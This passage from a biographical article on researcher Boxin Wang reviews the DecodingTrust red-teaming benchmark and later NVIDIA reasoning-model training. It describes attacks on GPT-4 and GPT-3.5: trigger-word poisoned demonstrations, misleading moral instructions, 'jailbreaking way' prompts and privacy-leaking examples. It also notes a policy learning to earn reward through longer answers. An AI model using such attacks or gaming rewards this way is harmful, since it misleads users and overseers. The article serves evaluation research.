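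They recovered far more addresses when they gave the model a person's name and five examples of other people's names and addresses. When the examples shared the person's email domain (the part after the @ sign), GPT-4 recovered up to 48.19% of addresses and GPT-3.5 up to 44.47%. Neither model reached 1% when the domains differed. Wang and colleagues take the higher figures as evidence that the models leak training data, but many organizations build addresses from names by a regular pattern, which five examples can reveal. A model could therefore get many addresses right without memorizing any. The test with original emails is better evidence of memorization, and its rates were much lower.

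Another test covered personal information that a user reveals during a conversation. The system prompt told the models to protect 18 kinds, such as phone numbers and passwords. GPT-4 protected all of them, while GPT-3.5 revealed several. When shown three examples of an assistant giving such information away, both models revealed every kind.

Whether the models revealed private news also depended on small differences in wording. GPT-4 could reveal news that someone had told it "confidentially" but did not reveal the same news when someone told it "in confidence". When the researchers asked whether telling a third person would be appropriate, neither model leaked anything in 100 attempts for each combination of wording and event.

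### Misleading examples, ethics and fairness

The results on misleading examples were mixed. The researchers showed the models 16 negative film reviews, half of which had a meaningless trigger word added and were labeled "positive". When new reviews contained the trigger word, GPT-4 gave the attacker's chosen answer, "positive", 89% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 30% of the time. However, GPT-4 was misled less often than GPT-3.5 by examples in which a grammatical feature happened to coincide with one answer.

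On a standard test of everyday moral judgment, GPT-4 scored 89.0% without examples, close to the 90.4% of the best model trained for the task. The team then chose 200 immoral acts from the test and added misleading instructions. Without those instructions, GPT-4 judged 4% of the acts not wrong and GPT-3.5 judged 6% not wrong. With an instruction that anything could count as acceptable, the rate rose to 100% for GPT-4 and 20% for GPT-3.5.

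DecodingTrust tested fairness by asking the models to predict from short descriptions whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The main measure was the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much. In the conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 but also less fair, and call this a tradeoff. On a test set with equal shares of high earners among men and women, the gap was 0.21 for GPT-4 and 0.17 for GPT-3.5, a small difference for a test on 200 people.

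The gaps grew to 0.71 and 0.46 on the most unbalanced set, but these figures don't show much about fairness. In that set every man was a high earner and no woman was, so a perfectly accurate model would have had a gap of 1. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap is twice the accuracy minus 1, which makes the "tradeoff" between accuracy and fairness unavoidable on this set. GPT-4's accuracy of 85.5% gives 0.71, and GPT-3.5's 73.0% gives 0.46, as reported.

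### Did GPT-4 fail because it follows instructions better?

Wang and colleagues repeatedly suggest that GPT-4 was easier to mislead than GPT-3.5 because it follows instructions more precisely. They usually add "potentially", which is justified because none of their experiments isolates this cause. GPT-4 was also larger and trained differently. A direct test would compare versions of one model that differed only in how well they followed instructions.

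Still, some results support the explanation. If it is right, GPT-4 should also obey protective instructions better, and it did in the test with personal information. The clearest support comes from a variant of the trigger-word experiment in which the prompt stated the attacker's rule explicitly. The attack's success rate rose from 11% to 100% for GPT-4, but only from 17% to 35% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 still classified 95% of ordinary reviews correctly, so it was following both the real task and the attacker's rule.

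Other results fit less well. When a system prompt gave GPT-4 the role of an immoral assistant, its error rate in identifying immoral acts in text-based games fell from 35% to 16%. Asking for an answer in a "jailbreaking way" raised GPT-3.5's error rate on the moral judgment test by 27 points and GPT-4's by only 10. GPT-4 was also more easily swayed than GPT-3.5 by added remarks that an act was accidental or had never happened, which are not instructions. Many people would judge an accident less harshly too, so counting every such answer as an error is questionable.

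The explanation therefore works well for direct commands, such as those in the toxicity and stereotype tests. It works less well for the failures caused by examples or added facts, where something else about GPT-4 may have been responsible.

### Overall scores, criticism and replies

The team combined the results into one score per perspective, from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. It also tested six open models. The table includes the strongest of these, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

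| Perspective | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 47.00 | 41.00 | 80.00 |
| Stereotype bias | 87.00 | 77.00 | 97.60 |
| Adversarial robustness | 56.69 | 64.04 | 51.01 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 73.58 | 87.55 | 75.65 |
| Adversarial demonstrations | 81.28 | 77.94 | 55.54 |
| Privacy | 70.13 | 66.11 | 97.39 |
| Machine ethics | 86.38 | 76.60 | 40.58 |
| Fairness | 77.57 | 63.67 | 100.00 |

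GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on six of the eight. (The paper's text says GPT-4 did best on adversarial demonstrations, but its table shows otherwise.) In AIhub's *Interview with Bo Li* (2024), Li said without qualification that GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5, and called this surprising and concerning. But the ranking depends heavily on how the hostile tests are weighted. In machine ethics, GPT-4 did better on both ordinary tests and fell behind only because hostile tests made up half of the score. A company whose users can't change the system prompt might reasonably weight the tests differently and prefer GPT-4.

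A model can also score well on some tests by being unhelpful. A model that predicts the same income for everyone gets 100 for fairness, as Llama 2 and three other open models did. Wang and colleagues warn that a model with a high fairness score can still predict poorly. On the test about recent news, a model that declined every question would get full marks.

The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, which has the weaknesses described above. DecodingTrust acknowledges that judgments of toxicity, bias, ethics and fairness are subjective, and leaves the comparison with human opinion to later work. It also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knew what was in the training data, so the team could only guess which styles and facts were new to the models.

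*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes *DecodingTrust* as one of the first broad tests of proprietary models, but counts it among benchmarks that capture models at a single point in time and can't show how problems change as models improve. Wang and colleagues had anticipated this objection and released their software so that others could test newer models. Because the prompts were public, developers could also train their models to pass those particular tests, so the team generated new prompts and kept them private.

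Microsoft, which sold services based on GPT-4 and employed one of the authors, responded on its research site. According to Microsoft Research's *DecodingTrust*, the team worked with the company's product groups and confirmed that the weaknesses did not affect its customer-facing services at the time. Microsoft attributed this partly to the protections that finished products add around the model. This is plausible, since the study tested the models directly and not the products built on them. But the statement includes no test results, and Microsoft had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The team also shared its findings with OpenAI, which mentioned the potential weaknesses in its published safety documentation.

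### Awards and later use

*DecodingTrust* won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine learning conferences. It was one of two winners in the datasets and benchmarks track, and won in the benchmark category. The announcement by Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, includes the paper's abstract but no reasons for the choice. In their award talk, the researchers listed Amazon, Anthropic and two US national laboratories, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, under "collaborations and integrations", without saying what each was doing.

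A year later the paper won the US National Security Agency's annual prize for the best scientific cybersecurity paper, chosen from 42 papers nominated by the public. Adam Tagert, technical director of the agency's Science of Security program, valued the work mainly as a framework that others could use to evaluate future models and compare them scientifically (NSA, 2024). He added that an AI company he did not name had already used it to build a public ranking of models. The prize was thus more for the method than for the scores of two models that were by then 21 months old. Both awards went to all 19 authors.

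## Language models at NVIDIA after the doctorate, 2024 to 2026

Most of Wang's papers from 2024 on describe how to train new language models, whereas DecodingTrust had tested another company's finished ones. He usually wrote these later papers with Ping, Shoeybi and Catanzaro. A poster at the 2024 AsiaCCS conference covers security weaknesses in applications that pass messages between users and a language model. dblp's *Boxin Wang* page lists him fourth of its seven authors. A preprint with the same title dates from November 2023, the month of his dissertation, so the poster probably belongs more to his doctoral research than to his work at NVIDIA.

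### Retrieval, images and long documents

RankRAG, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, continued the work on retrieval by using one language model both to rank passages and to write the answer. InstructRetro had shown that an ordinary model can make good use of passages in its prompt, but a system still has to choose those passages, often with a separate ranking model. Yue Yu was the first author and Wang the fourth.

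Wang had a larger role in NVLM, a family of models from September 2024 that take images as well as text, as one of five equal contributors. Training on images can weaken a model's ability with text, so the team also trained on a text-only data set and on math and reasoning problems that include images. Dai, Lee and colleagues report in *NVLM* that the finished models did better on text-only tasks than the language model they were built on, and rivaled OpenAI's GPT-4o on tasks with images. NVIDIA released the weights of a 72-billion-parameter version.

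Two other papers extended this work beyond still images. UNICORN (2024), which Wang wrote with a different group, presents a model that finds and describes moments in videos. Cosmos-Reason1, an NVIDIA preprint of March 2025, covers reasoning about the physical world, including by robots. Its 45 authors are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show what Wang contributed.

In April 2025 he returned to text in a study with Li and Chejian Xu, a co-author of SemAttack and DecodingTrust. They extended the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, of an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 128,000 tokens to 1, 2 and 4 million. They continued the model's pretraining to lengthen the window, then used instruction tuning to preserve its skill with short texts. The abstract, on the ACL Anthology's page *Boxin Wang*, reports leading results on long texts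 and competitive results on standard tests. The paper appeared in *Findings of ACL 2026*.

### Why Nemotron-Cascade trains in stages

The Nemotron-Cascade models are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the December 2025 paper *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues started from Alibaba's pretrained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these on answers from larger models, chiefly the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528, and then trained them with reinforcement learning.

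At each step of this training, the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The method, called GRPO, compares each reward with the others in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. Aᵢ is then about 1.7 for the correct answers and about −0.6 for the wrong ones. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The team therefore filtered out most such questions during the math stage.

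Cascade RL, NVIDIA's name for reinforcement learning in successive stages, avoids the problems of mixing tasks by training largely on one kind at a time. Mixing slows training because each update has to wait for the slowest reward. A simple rule can check a math answer almost instantly, but a program has to be run against its tests. Checking one batch of 1,024 programs took almost 20 minutes at first, and about 7 minutes after the team made the checks asynchronous. Answer lengths also differ: RLHF allowed up to 12,000 tokens and the code stage up to 48,000, so in a mixed batch the short answers would wait for the long ones. Mixing also makes it harder to choose training settings that suit every task.

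The team applied RLHF first, on prompts that excluded math and competitive programming. The reward came from a 72-billion-parameter model that the team had trained on 82,000 pairs of better and worse answers, some rated by people and others generated by language models.

In the instruction-following stage, a program checked whether each answer met explicit constraints, such as a word limit. This check alone would give full marks to a badly written summary that stayed within the limit. For models that always reason before answering, the team therefore gave each answer that met the constraints 1 point plus a quality score between 0 and 1, based on the RLHF reward model. An answer that broke a constraint got 0.

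The math stage gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for switching languages while working out the answer. The code stage gave 1 only to programs that passed every test. The last stage trained the model to fix bugs in real software, but without running the software, because doing so would have limited the amount of training data. Another language model, Kimi-Dev-72B, judged whether a proposed fix matched a human programmer's in meaning, and the reward was its estimated probability of "yes".

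### What each stage added

The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, after each stage. In ArenaHard, another language model judges answers to users' requests. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit constraints, AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench v6 contains programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software.

| Test | Fine-tuning | RLHF | Instructions | Math | Code | Software |
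|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 76.9 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| IFEval | 69.8 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.1 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 34.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 43.1 |

RLHF accounted for 9.2 of the 11.5 points gained on LiveCodeBench, although its prompts included no programming contest problems. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which helps the model finish within its token limit. The math stage added 1 point on AIME 2025 for this model and 7.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter model that started with a lower score.

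The researchers argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the model trains on its own answers, so it keeps producing old behavior that still earns rewards. The math and coding scores support this, since no later stage lowered them by more than a fraction of a point. The argument fits less well where rewards conflict. RLHF lowered the IFEval score by 13.6 points, partly because the reward model rewarded qualities that people like over exact compliance. The instruction stage more than reversed this drop but lowered the ArenaHard score by 2.9 points, which the model never regained.

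After all the stages, the model scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench v6 than its much larger teacher, DeepSeek-R1-0528 (74.6% against 73.3%). It scored well below the teacher on SWE-bench Verified (43.1% against 57.6%) and on graduate-level science questions (69.6% against 81.0%). Its score of 343.37 out of 600 on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, would have earned a silver medal.

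Users could choose whether one of the 8-billion-parameter models reasoned first or answered at once. On the math, coding and software tests in the table, it came within 1.3 points of a version that always reasoned, and it scored 6.5 points higher on IFEval. This is good evidence that small models can have the capacity for both modes.

The case for Cascade RL over mixed training is weaker. Wang and colleagues say that mixing gives worse results, but their main experiments do not compare Cascade RL with the same model trained on all the tasks together. They show that training in stages works and give good practical reasons for it, but they do not show that it produces a better model than mixed training.

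### Nemotron-Cascade 2 and on-policy distillation

In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, reduces the computation needed to write an answer. They started from the pretrained version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, fine-tuned it, and then trained it in seven more stages.

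| Stage | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | A program that checks explicit constraints |
| Mixed tasks | Checks on multiple-choice science answers, tool use and output format |
| On-policy distillation | Token-by-token comparison with earlier versions of the model |
| RLHF | A 235-billion-parameter language model that compares pairs of answers |
| Long documents | A language model that grades answers about long texts |
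| Code | Tests that a program must pass in full |
| Software repair | A language model's grade, then in a further round the results of running the software |

The second stage brings back some mixing by combining three kinds of task with similar answer lengths and checking times. The team saw no loss of performance from this. In 2026 the team also put instruction training before RLHF, because instruction training harmed ArenaHard scores while the new version of RLHF hardly affected instruction following. Wang and colleagues had tried that order for the 2025 model with two modes and got much worse results. Yang and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the model and its training data.

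With more stages, the model also lost more skills along the way. Some stages shortened its working and hurt its mathematics, for example. On-policy distillation recovers such skills by using earlier versions of the model as teachers. The current model, the student, writes an answer, and the teacher for that kind of task then assigns a probability to each token the student chose. For token yₜ, which follows the prompt and earlier text sₜ, the training signal is

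aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(yₜ | sₜ),

where π is the probability that each model gives to the token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student 30%, the signal is log 2, or about 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 10% and the student 40%, the signal is about −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. The signal approaches zero as the two models come to agree. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it wrote itself, so the corrections apply to situations that it actually gets into.

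The team used three teachers. The math teacher was the fine-tuned model before any reinforcement learning. The second teacher came from the early instruction and mixed-task stages, and the third was trained with RLHF. All three came from the same fine-tuned model and split text into the same tokens, which made the comparison straightforward.

Distillation works quickly because it gives feedback on every token, while GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer. In a test on mathematics alone, GRPO raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 91.0% in 25 steps. Distillation reached 92.0%, the teacher's level, within 30 steps. On ArenaHard's difficult technical requests, distillation raised the score from 71.5% to 85.5% in 52 steps, compared with 80.7% after 160 steps of RLHF. But the 52 steps do not include training the RLHF teacher, so the comparison understates the total training distillation requires.

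### Olympiad results and other tests

The second model reached gold-medal level on the problems from three 2025 competitions. It scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad and 439.28 out of 600 at the International Olympiad in Informatics, and solved 10 of 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams. Yang and colleagues describe it as the second model with downloadable parameters to do this, after a 671-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek.

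These results required far more computation than generating a single answer. For the mathematical olympiad, the standard procedure began with 128 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof. The model then rewrote the best proofs for up to eight rounds. For the informatics olympiad, it wrote 40 programs per round for up to 50 rounds on each part of a problem.

Jiafan He, a co-author who won a gold medal at the 2015 olympiad, reviewed the mathematics solutions, but a language model graded problem 2 because its long calculations were hard to check by hand. The model being tested scored 35 points, with full marks on five problems and none on the sixth. That was exactly the threshold for gold, so the medal depends on the automatic grade for problem 2.

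The trained model scored much higher on ordinary tests than Nemotron 3 Nano, which shares the same pretrained model. It scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 68.3% for Nano, and 50.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.8%. The two models also differ in their fine-tuning, so these gains don't measure the effect of Cascade RL alone. Reinforcement learning seems to have added little to software repair. The SWE-bench Verified score was 49.8% before the first round of the software stage, 50.8% after it and 50.2% for the finished model.

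Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, scored lower on LiveCodeBench v6 (74.6%) but much higher on SWE-bench Verified (69.2%) and better on tests of general knowledge. Both generations of Nemotron-Cascade are small models and are now well behind the strongest systems. NVIDIA's largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, has 550 billion parameters, according to a release notice on NVIDIA's *Sparse Attention Still Has a Dense Problem*.

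### RLHF and safety testing

Both papers discuss RLHF in detail, but mainly as a way to make answers more helpful and concise. Wang and colleagues found that with a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the language model learned to earn higher rewards by writing longer answers. With a reward model of 72 billion parameters, answer lengths stayed much more stable and mathematics scores were about 3% higher.

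The papers report little about safety. The first team included safety examples in its fine-tuning data and chose RLHF prompts partly to improve harmlessness. It also tested how well the reward model judged safety-related answers. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 93.92%, but this score doesn't measure the behavior of the model trained on its rewards. For the second model, Yang and colleagues included about 4,000 examples of suitable refusals among more than 25 million fine-tuning examples and added artificial safety data to RLHF.

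Neither paper's results include a test of refusals, toxicity, privacy or resistance to hostile prompts. The tests under "alignment" cover users' preferences, instruction following and, for the second model, long conversations. NVIDIA may have tested safety separately, but these papers don't show whether the training made the models safer or less safe. This is worth checking because both Cascade models were trained intensively to follow instructions, and DecodingTrust found that GPT-4 was more likely than GPT-3.5 to obey some harmful instructions.

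### Credit and latest known position

Wang is listed first on the 2025 paper because the equal contributors appear in alphabetical order by first name. The 2026 paper uses the reverse order, and he is fifth, again as an equal contributor. Wei Ping led the effort, according to both papers.

Wang was still working at NVIDIA in about May 2026, when he updated the Nemotron-Cascade 2 files on Hugging Face. The month is an estimate because his profile there, *Boxin Wang*, shows how long ago he made each update rather than the date.
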